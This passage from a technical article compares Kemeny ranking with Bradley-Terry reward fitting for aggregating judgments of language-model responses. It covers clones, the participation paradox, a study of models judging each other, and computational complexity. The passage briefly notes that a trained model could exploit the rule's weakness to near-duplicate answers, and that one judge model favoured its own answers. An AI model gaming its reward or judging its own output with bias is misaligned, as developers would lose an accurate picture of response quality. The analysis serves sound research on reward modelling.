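In an election, clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. In a table of separate comparisons, the nearest equivalent is a pair of responses that receive the same votes against all the others. P and Q in the eleven-vote example are such a pair, since each loses to Y by 9 to 2 and beats X by 8 to 3. The judges also barely distinguish between them.

If the language model had generated only X, Y and P, the Kemeny ranking would be X, Y, P, because that order overrules only the smallest majority, P over X. If the model then produces Q, a reworded copy of P, the ranking becomes Y, P, Q, X. X falls from first to last, although no judge has changed a verdict.

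The Borda rule has the same weakness. Without Q, X leads with 13 votes to 10 each for Y and P, but adding Q puts Y in the lead. Copeland's rule ties X, Y and P without Q, and adding Q puts X behind Y and P. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method put X first and Y second in both cases. They satisfy clone independence because they compare individual majorities by size, so repeating a majority does not make it stronger.

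This is probably the Kemeny rule's most important failure for sampled responses. A language model that answers the same question eight times will often repeat essentially the same answer. A common answer then has more influence on the ranking than a rare one simply because the model repeats it. A developer could merge responses with nearly the same wording before collecting votes, or use ranked pairs. Merging requires a similarity test, which may treat two solutions to a math problem as the same even when a single different digit makes one of them wrong.

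### Extra judgments that backfire

The Kemeny rule violates the participation condition, which requires that casting a vote never hurt the response the voter ranks first. In the eleven-vote example, the Kemeny ranking is Y, P, Q, X. If two more annotators vote and both rank the responses Y, X, P, Q, then X, Y, P, Q has an agreement of 50 and Y, P, Q, X has an agreement of 49. Their votes therefore cause X to replace Y, their first choice, at the top of the ranking.

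The two annotators preferred Y to X, which reduced the margin for X over Y from 9 to 7. But they also preferred X to both P and Q, which reduced the margins for P over X and Q over X from 5 to 3 each. A ranking that puts Y above X now overrules a margin of 7, while one that puts X above both P and Q overrules margins that total only 6.

The annotators are worse off only if they care mainly about first place, because their own ranking differs from the old result on two pairs and from the new one on only one. In general, adding annotators who share a ranking never moves the Kemeny ranking further from theirs in Kendall tau distance. The old result was at least as close to the original votes as the new one, so the new result can replace it only if it is at least as close to the added ranking.

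Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule satisfying the Condorcet condition can violate participation when there are at least four options and enough voters. A developer who buys more judgments may therefore see a response demoted even if every new judge ranks it first. So it is unwise to stop collecting votes as soon as a preferred response reaches the top, or to treat a change of winner as evidence that the new judges disliked the previous winner.

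### Strategic and biased judges

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by reporting a false preference. In the nine-vote example, the Kemeny rule chooses A, the last choice of the two annotators who rank B, C, A. If both report C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and wins. The two annotators gain from this false report because they prefer C to A.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Stanford's chapter also covers, extends the problem to almost every rule that picks a single winner from three or more options. If every option can win and no single voter always decides the result, some voter will sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences.

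Annotators rarely have as much at stake as voters in an election, but the chapter warns that they may label strategically if they expect certain patterns to benefit them. Strategic labeling also requires knowing roughly how others will vote. A generative reward model that answers isolated queries lacks this information, and its biases are a more likely problem than strategy. The language model being trained doesn't vote, but it determines which responses the judges compare, so it could benefit from the rule's sensitivity to near-duplicates without intending to.

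### A comparison with human rankings

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested several of these rules on rankings produced by language models. Six 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, which were shown in random order without the models' names. For each question, the researchers combined the six rankings using the Kemeny rule, Borda, Copeland and other methods, and compared the results with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena.

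The study therefore asks how well each rule recovers a ranking of models. It does not use the rankings to train anything.

The main results come from GenOverall, a set of general questions that GPT-4 wrote for the study. Both measures in the table run from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement with the human ranking:

| Method | Mean Pearson correlation | Mean Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
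| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |

Dodgson's rule scores each option by how many swaps of adjacent options in the voters' rankings it needs to become the Condorcet winner. It scored slightly higher than the Kemeny rule on Kendall's tau. Combining judges by the Kemeny rule did better than any single model, the best of which had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.313.

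The differences between the rules are small. Six models form 15 pairs, and ordering one more pair as humans did raises tau by 0.133. The Kemeny rule's advantage of 0.04 over Copeland therefore amounts to about one extra pair in every three questions. The Pearson correlations also vary greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.54.

Such results may depend heavily on the details of the program. Gao and colleagues describe one of the other methods they tested, Kendall aggregation, as equivalent to the Kemeny rule when all rankings are complete. Yet it scored 0.345 on the Pearson measure, 0.022 below the Kemeny rule and almost as low as Copeland, which was 0.025 below. Missing rankings or different ways of breaking ties could explain this, and ties are likely with six judges. The paper's appendix also gives different figures for GenOverall, with Dodgson ahead of Kemeny by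 0.452 to 0.436.

The pattern across datasets is stronger evidence. The study used ten sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, programming, creative writing and Chinese. The Kemeny rule had a higher mean Pearson correlation than both Copeland and Borda on all ten, by 0.02 to 0.08. Dodgson did better than Kemeny on the programming questions and on one of the Chinese sets. The ten results are not fully independent, because the same six models judged every set and the human rankings came from the same website.

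Using Chatbot Arena as the standard also has a drawback. Its users had not compared the six answers to each question, and the researchers instead applied one human ranking of the models to all the questions in a set. The best model overall does not give the best answer every time, so a rule that ranked the answers to one question perfectly could score poorly on that question.

In the same study, one biased judge among six had little effect on the Kemeny ranking because the models' biases favored different answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its own GenOverall answers an average position of 3.0, while the other models gave them 3.9. When the researchers excluded each model's vote for itself, the combined ranking barely changed, with Haiku moving from 3.98 to 4.02.

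Gao and colleagues did not test ranked pairs or Schulze's method, the two rules here that are immune to near-duplicates. Their experiment would also have been unlikely to reveal that advantage, because each question had only one answer from each model. A developer using reinforcement learning samples several answers from the same model.

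## The Kemeny ranking and the Bradley-Terry fit compared

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score, and sorting the responses by score gives a ranking. The fit therefore works as a voting rule, although developers usually treat it as a statistical estimate. It can produce a different ranking from the Kemeny rule even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

### How each method penalizes a disagreement

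Both methods minimize a total penalty over all the judgments. For a judgment that prefers i to j, let d = r_i − r_j be the gap between their scores. The Kemeny penalty is 1 if d is negative and 0 if d is positive. The Bradley-Terry penalty is log(1 + e^(−d)), which equals −log σ(d).

| Score gap d | Kemeny penalty | Bradley-Terry penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 |
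| −4 | 1 | 4.02 |

The Kemeny penalty depends only on which response is ranked higher, while the Bradley-Terry penalty grows as the score gap in the wrong direction widens. The Bradley-Terry penalty also never reaches zero, so even a judgment consistent with the current scores pushes them further apart. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats Bradley-Terry as one of a family of methods that penalize a disagreement more when the gap is larger.

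A lopsided vote on one pair can change the Bradley-Terry order of another pair. If everybody prefers B to C, the fit lowers its loss by raising B's score, which may put B above A.

### Why Bradley-Terry orders responses by total votes

Suppose that every response has its own score, which can take any value. Let n_ij = w_ij + w_ji be the number of judgments on a pair. The total loss is

L = − the sum over all pairs of [w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + w_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)].

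At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. Since the derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z), this condition simplifies to

the sum over j of w_ij = the sum over j of n_ij × σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the number of votes i received, and the right side is the number the model predicts for i. The best-fitting scores therefore make every response's predicted total equal its actual total.

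Now suppose that every pair has the same number of judgments, n. Adding n/2 to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself, gives

votes for i + n/2 = n × f(r_i), where f(t) = the sum over all responses k of σ(t − r_k).

Because f is the same increasing function for every response, a response with more votes has a higher Bradley-Terry score. The total number of votes is the Borda score, so Bradley-Terry and Borda give the same order.

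Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on totals to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 for ranking tournament players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that the model had generated the results, but the derivation above requires only that the votes have a finite best fit.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) states that Bradley-Terry is the only statistical model of paired comparisons for which the number of wins is a sufficient statistic. This means its scores depend only on how often each pair was compared and how many votes each response received in total, whereas the Kemeny rule needs the results of individual pairs.

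### Five annotators without a cycle

The earlier example of five annotators, in which Borda passes over a Condorcet winner, also gives different Kemeny and Bradley-Terry rankings. Three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments. The Bradley-Terry ranking is B, A, C, which agrees with 10.

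B received 7 votes, A received 6 and C received 2, so Bradley-Terry must put B first. Setting C's score to zero, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. They give these predictions:

| Pair | Share of votes | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three predictions are wrong by about 0.18. The errors are the same size because each option's predicted vote total has to match its actual total. For A, the shortfall in predicted votes against B equals the excess against C.

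If we require A to score at least as high as B, the fit's lowest possible loss rises only slightly, from 8.39 to 8.47, and the two scores are then equal.

If the responses lie on one scale of quality, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the unanimous vote for B over C is evidence that B is strong, and it is reasonable to use it when deciding whether to rank B above A. If each judgment is instead right with the same probability p, the size of B's lead over C gives no information about A, and A, B, C is the more likely order.

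### A cycle that disappears from the scores

In the nine-vote example, whose majorities form a cycle, A has 11 votes in total, while B and C have 8 each. Bradley-Terry therefore gives B and C the same score and places A about 0.45 above them. The Kemeny rule also puts A first, but it places B above C.

B and C tie although B won their direct comparison by 6 to 3. B's advantage there exactly offsets its heavier loss to A. Other vote tables have the same totals:

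| A against B | B against C | A against C | Cycle | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–2 | 6–3 | 4–5 | yes | A, B, C |
| 6–3 | 5–4 | 5–4 | no | A, B, C |
| 5–4 | 4–5 | 6–3 | no | A, C, B |

Each row moves one vote against the direction of the cycle on all three pairs, so every response gains one vote and loses one. Bradley-Terry gives the same scores for all three tables. A developer who keeps only the scores cannot tell whether the majorities formed a cycle, or whether the majority preferred B or C.

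Comparing the predictions with the votes would reveal the problem. In the original table, the model predicts 5.5 votes for A over B, 4.5 for B over C and 3.5 for C over A, underestimating each preference in the cycle by 1.5 votes. In the second table, the corresponding errors are only half a vote.

### Annotators with different preferences

Training data usually comes from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry combines these people's preferences by Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, scores that can take any value, and a small penalty on the squared scores, which ensures that there is exactly one finite solution.

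They study hidden context, which is anything that influences a judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input. The most obvious case is the annotator's identity. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

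The Kemeny rule would rank the two responses the same way, because with only two it follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average benefit, however much data it has. Pairwise choices do not record how much each person gains or loses.

With more responses, Borda captures a little of this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile position across annotators, so a response loses more when someone places it last than when they place it just below their favorite. Halpern and colleagues say this favors broadly acceptable responses, and mention the classic criticism that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. Bradley-Terry also recovers the order of average benefit in some cases, for example, when individual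 deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

An experiment shows what can happen when one score has to combine two goals. Researchers trained one reward model on the HH-RLHF dataset's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52.4 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7 percent, and the combined model 25.1 percent. A version that predicted a range of scores for each response and used the low end reduced the rate to 13.4 percent, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary combined model. A Kemeny ranking would not have helped, because the dataset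 has only two responses per conversation.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Borda and Bradley-Terry can rank responses differently when some pairs have more judgments than others. The Bradley-Terry fit's predicted win total for each response must still match the actual one, but that total now depends on how often people compared it and with which other responses.

The following two tables have the same vote shares, but the second has ten times as many judgments on B and C:

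| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 12–8 | 12–8 | 15–5 | 0.77, 0.70, 0 |
| More votes on one pair | 12–8 | 12–8 | 150–50 | 0.95, 1.03, 0 |

The extra votes move B from second place to first in the Bradley-Terry fit, although they only confirm that three quarters of judges prefer B to C. With 200 judgments on this pair, the fit has to keep B's score about 1.10 above C's, the gap that matches a 75 percent share. Given that gap, A's 60 percent share against C would put A well below B, while its 60 percent share against B would put A well above B. The fit compromises by placing A slightly below B. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C in both tables because every majority agrees with that order.

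Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) give a similar example in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C, so B comes first despite losing to A. If we keep the single vote for C over B and change only the number of votes for B over C, A and B have equal scores when that number is 4, and B comes first when it is higher.

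B's high share over C would be enough to keep B ahead even if every pair had the same number of judgments. With the vote shares unchanged, A's shares would add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.31. Ge and colleagues write that the 2020 results depend strongly on unequal counts, and Xiao and colleagues make the same point about the counterexample, but this is not quite right for this case.

Noothigattu and colleagues also drew vote shares uniformly at random for three responses, always with majorities for A over B, A over C and B over C. The Bradley-Terry fit contradicted the majority order in 16.6 percent of cases. When each pair is compared equally often, the equivalence with Borda gives an exact rate of one in six. Real vote shares are not uniformly random, so these rates don't estimate how often developers encounter the problem.

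Uneven data can also lead both methods to reverse a preference that two groups share when their data are merged. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, each group prefers A to C by 6 to 4. The first group also prefers C to B by 100 to 1, and the second prefers B to A by 100 to 1. Both methods rank A above C in each group, but they rank C above A in the merged data because the large majorities for C over B and B over A outweigh the 12 to 8 majority for A over C.

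A developer can remove the effect of unequal counts by dividing each pair's loss by its number of judgments. If every pair has at least one judgment, the Bradley-Terry ranking then matches the Borda ranking computed from the vote shares, but pairs with few judgments count as much as pairs with many.

### What Bradley-Terry does better

Bradley-Terry is easy to fit. If the scores are free or are a linear function of fixed features of the response, the loss is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. This no longer holds when a developer trains all the layers of a neural network. Convexity also limits what the model can represent, since *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that parametric models able to represent cycles lose it.

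Bradley-Terry scores also measure how far apart the responses are. A Kemeny ranking of A, B, C is the same whether A is far ahead or barely ahead, but the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores gives a predicted share of votes. If A and B are the only responses and three of five people prefer A, the predicted share for A is 60 percent. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model could use this information to give each answer in proportion to its support. They prove that Bradley-Terry recovers the right proportions whenever some set of proportions matches all the pairwise vote shares.

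When the votes contain large cycles, however, the gaps can be misleading. In the eleven-vote example, X beats Y by 10 to 1, but their win totals are 16 and 19. The fitted scores are all close together, and the model predicts that X would beat Y only about 43 percent of the time.

Bradley-Terry also makes better use of incomplete data. Suppose A beats B by 8 to 1 and C by 5 to 4, and nobody has compared B with C. The Kemeny rule leaves B and C tied. Bradley-Terry estimates from their results against A that C is stronger, and predicts that C would beat B 86 percent of the time. This estimate depends on the logistic formula being right, but a developer who has to rank all 32 models in the sparse Chatbot Arena data needs an assumption like this.

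Bradley-Terry's most important advantage for reward models is that its score can be a function of the text, so a trained model can score a response that no annotator has compared with anything. A Kemeny ranking covers only the responses in the vote table, and adding a new one requires new comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit may no longer be equivalent to Borda once responses share parameters, and Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can contradict a unanimous vote.

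The best Bradley-Terry scores may be infinite. If a response wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a finite fit exists only if, within each connected group of responses, a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. The five annotators' votes meet this condition even though C never beats B, because C beats A in some votes and A beats B in some. When votes don't meet it, a penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* suggests ranking sports teams instead by the share of games each would be expected to win if it played all the others equally often.

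Developers can also modify the model by replacing its logistic curve with one fitted to the data, as in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026). The fitted curve may be flat in places but never slopes downward, so responses with different scores can have a predicted share of exactly 50 percent. The paper therefore recommends ranking responses by Borda scores computed from the predictions. This version produces more ties, which the paper describes as appropriate when there are too few comparisons to decide.

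Near-duplicates are a problem for both the standard Bradley-Terry fit and the Kemeny rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response according to how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded cluster get small weights, so adding another paraphrase has little effect. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts.

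### The case that Bradley-Terry already follows the majority

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (June 2025), Xiao and colleagues ask why training with human feedback works so well if Bradley-Terry can rank a Condorcet winner below another response. They answer that developers usually collect no more than one label for each comparison.

Their stronger formal assumption is that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. Bradley-Terry therefore orders the responses by total wins. With one label per pair, a response's total is also the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score.

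Among n responses, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and no other response can have more than n − 2, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first. If the labels contain no cycles, they form a consistent order in which the responses have n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0 wins. The Bradley-Terry scores reproduce this order, which is also the Kemeny ranking. Bradley-Terry therefore satisfies both the Condorcet condition and pairwise majority consistency on such data.

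The proof has a gap because it sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, which assumes a finite solution. The theorem is about a response that wins all its comparisons, and such a response has no finite best score. The small penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use would close the gap. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, it adds λr_i to the predicted total in the condition above. The new total still increases with r_i, so more wins still mean a higher score.

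A more serious limitation is that the "majority" on each pair is one person's choice. Suppose we draw a random member of the five-annotator group to label each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, which has probability 0.40. The remaining 24 percent of the time, the labels form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that Bradley-Terry ranks a response first if it wins both of its comparisons, but that response is more often B than A, even though a majority of the group prefers A to each of the others. The Kemeny rule could do no better with the same three labels.

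The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model shares parameters between prompts and probably averages the labels on similar comparisons to some extent. If it averages enough of them, the proportion of people who prefer each response affects the fit again, and the fit should move back toward the Borda order of the whole group.

If developers do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority vote first and training on a single label for each pair. The fit then follows Copeland's rule. For the five annotators, A gets two wins, B one and C none, so the order is A, B, C, as under the Kemeny rule. However, the score gaps no longer reflect the strength of the preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the good properties of single labels "largely incidental" because developers use single labels to save money.

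### Choosing between them

For a typical preference dataset, with two responses per prompt and one label per pair, Bradley-Terry is the obvious choice. The Kemeny rule would only return the labels, while a Bradley-Terry reward model can learn from them how to score new responses. Bradley-Terry also suits large, sparse sets of comparisons, such as those between models on Chatbot Arena, provided the results connect all the models.

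The Kemeny rule is better suited to a small, fixed set of responses when judges have compared every pair several times and the developer wants the ranking to respect the majority preference on each pair. An example is a set of eight responses for which a generative reward model has given repeated verdicts on every pair. If the size of the differences matters too, the developer could report the Bradley-Terry scores alongside the ranking. Where the scores order the responses differently, the result depends on the method.

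The choice also depends on how much the developer trusts the logistic formula. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) summarizes research on estimators that assume only an underlying order of the options, with no particular curve. They perform significantly better than Bradley-Terry methods when the data do not follow a score-based model, and their guarantees are worse by at most a logarithmic factor when the data do. These results support the Kemeny rule's weaker assumptions, but they do not show that its rankings are more accurate, because the estimators are different methods.

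## The cost of computing a Kemeny ranking

Bradley-Terry scores take little computation because small adjustments lead steadily to the best fit. But a program that improves a ranking by swapping two neighbors at a time can stop at a ranking that isn't the best. In the eleven-vote example, no such swap improves the ranking X, Y, P, Q, which has an agreement of 40, even though Y, P, Q, X has an agreement of 41.

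The simplest method that always works is to score every ranking. Eight responses have 40,320 rankings, and scoring each one means adding up 28 vote counts, or about 1.1 million additions in all. A laptop does this in a moment. Sixteen responses have about 21 trillion rankings, so scoring them all is no longer practical.

### Why nobody has a fast general method

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

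Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. The argument, which Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, summarizes, starts from the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is itself NP-hard. Take any directed graph with at most one arrow between two points. For each arrow from a to b, add two annotators:

- One ranks a first, b second, and the other options below them in any order.
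- The other ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by a and then b.

A directed graph can be turned into pairwise preferences by adding two annotators for each arrow from a to b. Both prefer a to b, and they disagree about every other pair, so together they add a margin of 2 for a over b and change no other margin. The margins that a ranking overrules then add up to twice the number of arrows it contradicts. A Kemeny ranking minimizes this total, so the arrows it contradicts form a minimum feedback arc set. A fast method for computing Kemeny rankings would therefore also give a fast method for finding minimum feedback arc sets.

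This construction needs two annotators for every arrow, which leaves open whether the problem is easier with a few annotators. With two it is easy, since either one's ranking is optimal. Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar showed in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four. A later explanation is that placing an extra point in the middle of every arrow doesn't change the size of the minimum feedback arc set, and four rankings can produce any graph of this form.

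The case of three annotators remained open for 25 years, until Peters proved in July 2026 that it is NP-hard too. Adding two annotators with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged, so the problem is hard for every fixed number of annotators from three up. The proof encodes the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a block of options with exactly two best orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two more options, which cause less disagreement if the link's ends are in different groups. The best division can therefore be read off the Kemeny ranking. Peters credits a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with finding the proof, which he simplified and then verified in the proof-checking language Lean with help from Claude models.

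When a generative reward model judges every pair once, combining its verdicts is no easier than combining rankings. The verdicts form a tournament, a graph with exactly one arrow between every two points. A Kemeny ranking contradicts as few of these arrows as possible, and the arrows it contradicts are a minimum feedback arc set. Researchers asked in 1992 whether finding such a set is NP-hard for tournaments, and Alon and Conitzer separately proved in 2006 that it is.

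### Finding only the best response

Finding only the top response in a Kemeny ranking is also hard, and Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel determined the exact complexity of this problem in 2005. You can prove that some ranking has a disagreement of at most 50 just by showing the ranking. To prove that A comes first in a Kemeny ranking, you also have to show that no other ranking has less disagreement, and nobody knows a short proof of that in general.

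A computer could still answer the question quickly if it had a solver for NP problems. With eight responses and eight judgments per pair, the lowest disagreement is a whole number between 0 and 224. The computer could use the solver to check whether any ranking has a disagreement of at most 112, then keep halving the range, and find the minimum in eight checks. A ninth check would determine whether a ranking with A first reaches that minimum. The class Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly this way, with a number of checks proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that finding a Kemeny winner is as hard as any problem in this class.

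These theorems describe how the work grows as the number of options increases. They do not make eight responses difficult.

### Dynamic programming

Brute force repeats a lot of work. If responses A and B fill the first two places and A above B is the better order, it remains better however the other responses are ranked. Dynamic programming uses this by finding the best order for every subset of the responses, starting with the smallest.

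Let best(S) be the highest agreement that any ranking of the subset S can reach, counting only judgments between its members. If response j comes last, all the other members are above it, so every vote for one of them over j counts, whatever order they are in. Therefore

best(S) = the maximum over j in S of [best(S without j) + the sum of w_ij over the other members i].

A single response has no pairs, so its value is zero. The nine-vote example, in which A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, gives these values:

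| Subset | Agreement for each choice of last place | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B last: 7; A last: 2 | B |
| A, C | A last: 5; C last: 4 | A |
| B, C | C last: 6; B last: 3 | C |
| A, B, C | C last: 7 + 4 + 6 = 17; B last: 5 + 7 + 3 = 15; A last: 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 | C |

In the final row, the first number in each sum comes from an earlier row. The table gives the ranking from the bottom up. C is last among all three, and B is last among the remaining two, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C.

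For m responses there are 2^m − 1 nonempty subsets, which is the number of table entries that *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) gives. Each response belongs to half of all subsets, so the program considers m × 2^(m−1) choices of last place:

| Responses | Pairs | Rankings | Choices of last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 120 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 524,288 |
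| 20 | 190 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 10.5 million |
| 30 | 435 | 2.7 × 10³² | 16.1 billion |

The method is practical for up to 20 responses or slightly more. With 30, the table has more than a billion entries and takes several gigabytes of memory.

The program can also use the same table to find tied rankings. If it records every choice for last place that reaches the maximum, instead of only one, it can list all the Kemeny rankings or pick one at random.

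With a small change, the program can also calculate the probability that the winning ranking is correct for a given accuracy p, under the assumptions used earlier for the nine-vote example. Let total(S) be 1 for a single response, and otherwise

total(S) = the sum over j in S of [total(S without j) × (p / (1 − p))^v_j],

where v_j is the number of votes for the other members of S over j. The probability of a ranking π is then (p / (1 − p))^Agree(π) divided by the total for the full set. This takes about as many steps as finding the ranking.

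### The integer program

For larger problems, researchers usually write the Kemeny rule as an integer program, a list of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let x_ij be 1 if the ranking places i above j, and 0 if it doesn't. The program is

minimize the sum over all pairs of (w_ji × x_ij + w_ij × x_ji)

subject to

- x_ij = 0 or 1 for every i and j,
- x_ij + x_ji = 1 for every pair,
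- x_ij + x_jk + x_ki ≥ 1 for every ordered choice of three responses.

The quantity to minimize is the disagreement. The second condition places one response of each pair above the other, and the third rules out cycles. If j were above i, k above j and i above k, then x_ij, x_jk and x_ki would all be zero, which the third condition forbids. Ruling out cycles of three is enough because every longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

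Without the third condition, the solution to the nine-vote example would follow all three majorities. The condition x_BA + x_CB + x_AC ≥ 1 requires reversing at least one of them, and the solver reverses C over A because that adds the least to the disagreement.

Solvers typically begin by letting each x_ij take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than that of the original. If all the values are whole numbers, the solver has found a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise it picks a fractional x_ij and solves two new problems, one with i above j and one with j above i. It can abandon a branch as soon as the relaxed minimum there is no better than a ranking it has already found.

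The number of cycle conditions grows with the cube of the number of responses, from 112 for eight responses to 323,400 for a hundred and about 332 million for a thousand. *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* (2017) reports that even the relaxed problem took a prohibitive amount of computation for this reason.

### Splitting the problem

A program can often settle much of the ranking before it starts the search. Suppose the responses form two groups, and every member of the first beats every member of the second by a majority. Every Kemeny ranking then places the whole first group above the second. Otherwise, some member of the second group would be directly above a member of the first, and a Kemeny ranking never contradicts the majority on two adjacent responses. The program can therefore rank each group separately and join the results.

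Splitting the responses into groups can greatly reduce the work, because the work grows exponentially with the number of responses. If eight responses split into groups of five and three, dynamic programming requires checking 80 + 12 = 92 choices of last place instead of 1,024.

Comparing margins can settle the order of more pairs. Suppose x beats y, but a ranking places y above x with other responses between them. Moving y to just below x gains the margin of x over y but loses y's margin over each response between them that y beats. If the gain is larger than the greatest possible loss, the ranking was not optimal, so every Kemeny ranking places x above y. The same reasoning applies to moving x up to just above y.

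In the nine-vote example, this test is enough to find the entire ranking:

- A beats B by a margin of 5. Moving B below A can lose at most B's margin of 3 over C, so A is above B.
- B beats C by a margin of 3. Moving C below B can lose at most C's margin of 1 over A, so B is above C.

In the eleven-vote example, repeated tests establish that Y ranks above P and P above Q, but they don't determine X's position, so four of the 24 possible rankings remain.

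Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*, strengthen the test by taking the best weighted average of the two moves. Each pair they settle reduces the number of responses that can lie between other pairs, so they repeat the test until it settles no more pairs. In one example, four annotators rank eight responses. Majorities alone separate only the last response from the other seven, whereas the stronger test splits the responses into groups of four, two, one and one. Dynamic programming would then consider 38 choices of last place instead of 449.

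Other shortcuts work only when each annotator has submitted a complete ranking. In *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*, Phung and Hamel (2024) discuss the 3/4-majority rule: if at least three quarters of annotators agree on how an option compares with each of the others, every Kemeny ranking follows those majorities for that option. The remaining options then split into those above it and those below it. Phung and Hamel also prove that with n options, a majority larger than 1 − 1/n always prevails. For eight options and nine annotators, a vote of 8 to 1 is enough.

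Neither shortcut is safe when a generative reward model compares each pair separately, because unanimous votes could form a cycle. The margin test avoids this problem because it uses only the table of votes.

### How long exact solution takes

In 2006, integer programming could rank 40 options within seconds for some sets of votes. But on a 3 GHz Pentium computer, it could not solve some randomly generated cases with 40 options and only five voters in any useful amount of time.

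Phung and Hamel's 2025 tests ran on a MacBook Air laptop with an M2 processor, using Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programs. They used thousands of datasets from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, and grouped them by size and by how strongly the voters disagreed. The mean times for the groups with the most disagreement were:

| Options | Datasets | Splitting by majorities only | With the stronger test |
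|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 6 | 4.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 81–120 | 51 | 10.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 161–700 | 199 | 40.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 321–1,080 | 569 | not run | 3.5 seconds |

The last row covers datasets that still had more than 200 options in one group after splitting by majorities. The simpler method often exceeded the five-minute limit on such datasets, so Phung and Hamel did not test it there. The stronger method also failed on four datasets, which are excluded from the averages.

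The amount of disagreement among voters affects computing time as much as the number of options does. In a separate test with 100 options and votes drawn from a Mallows model, solvers finished within five minutes on all but four of 2,400 sets of votes. Those four sets each had only five voters, who under the model had a 50.5 percent chance of ordering a pair correctly, barely better than guessing.

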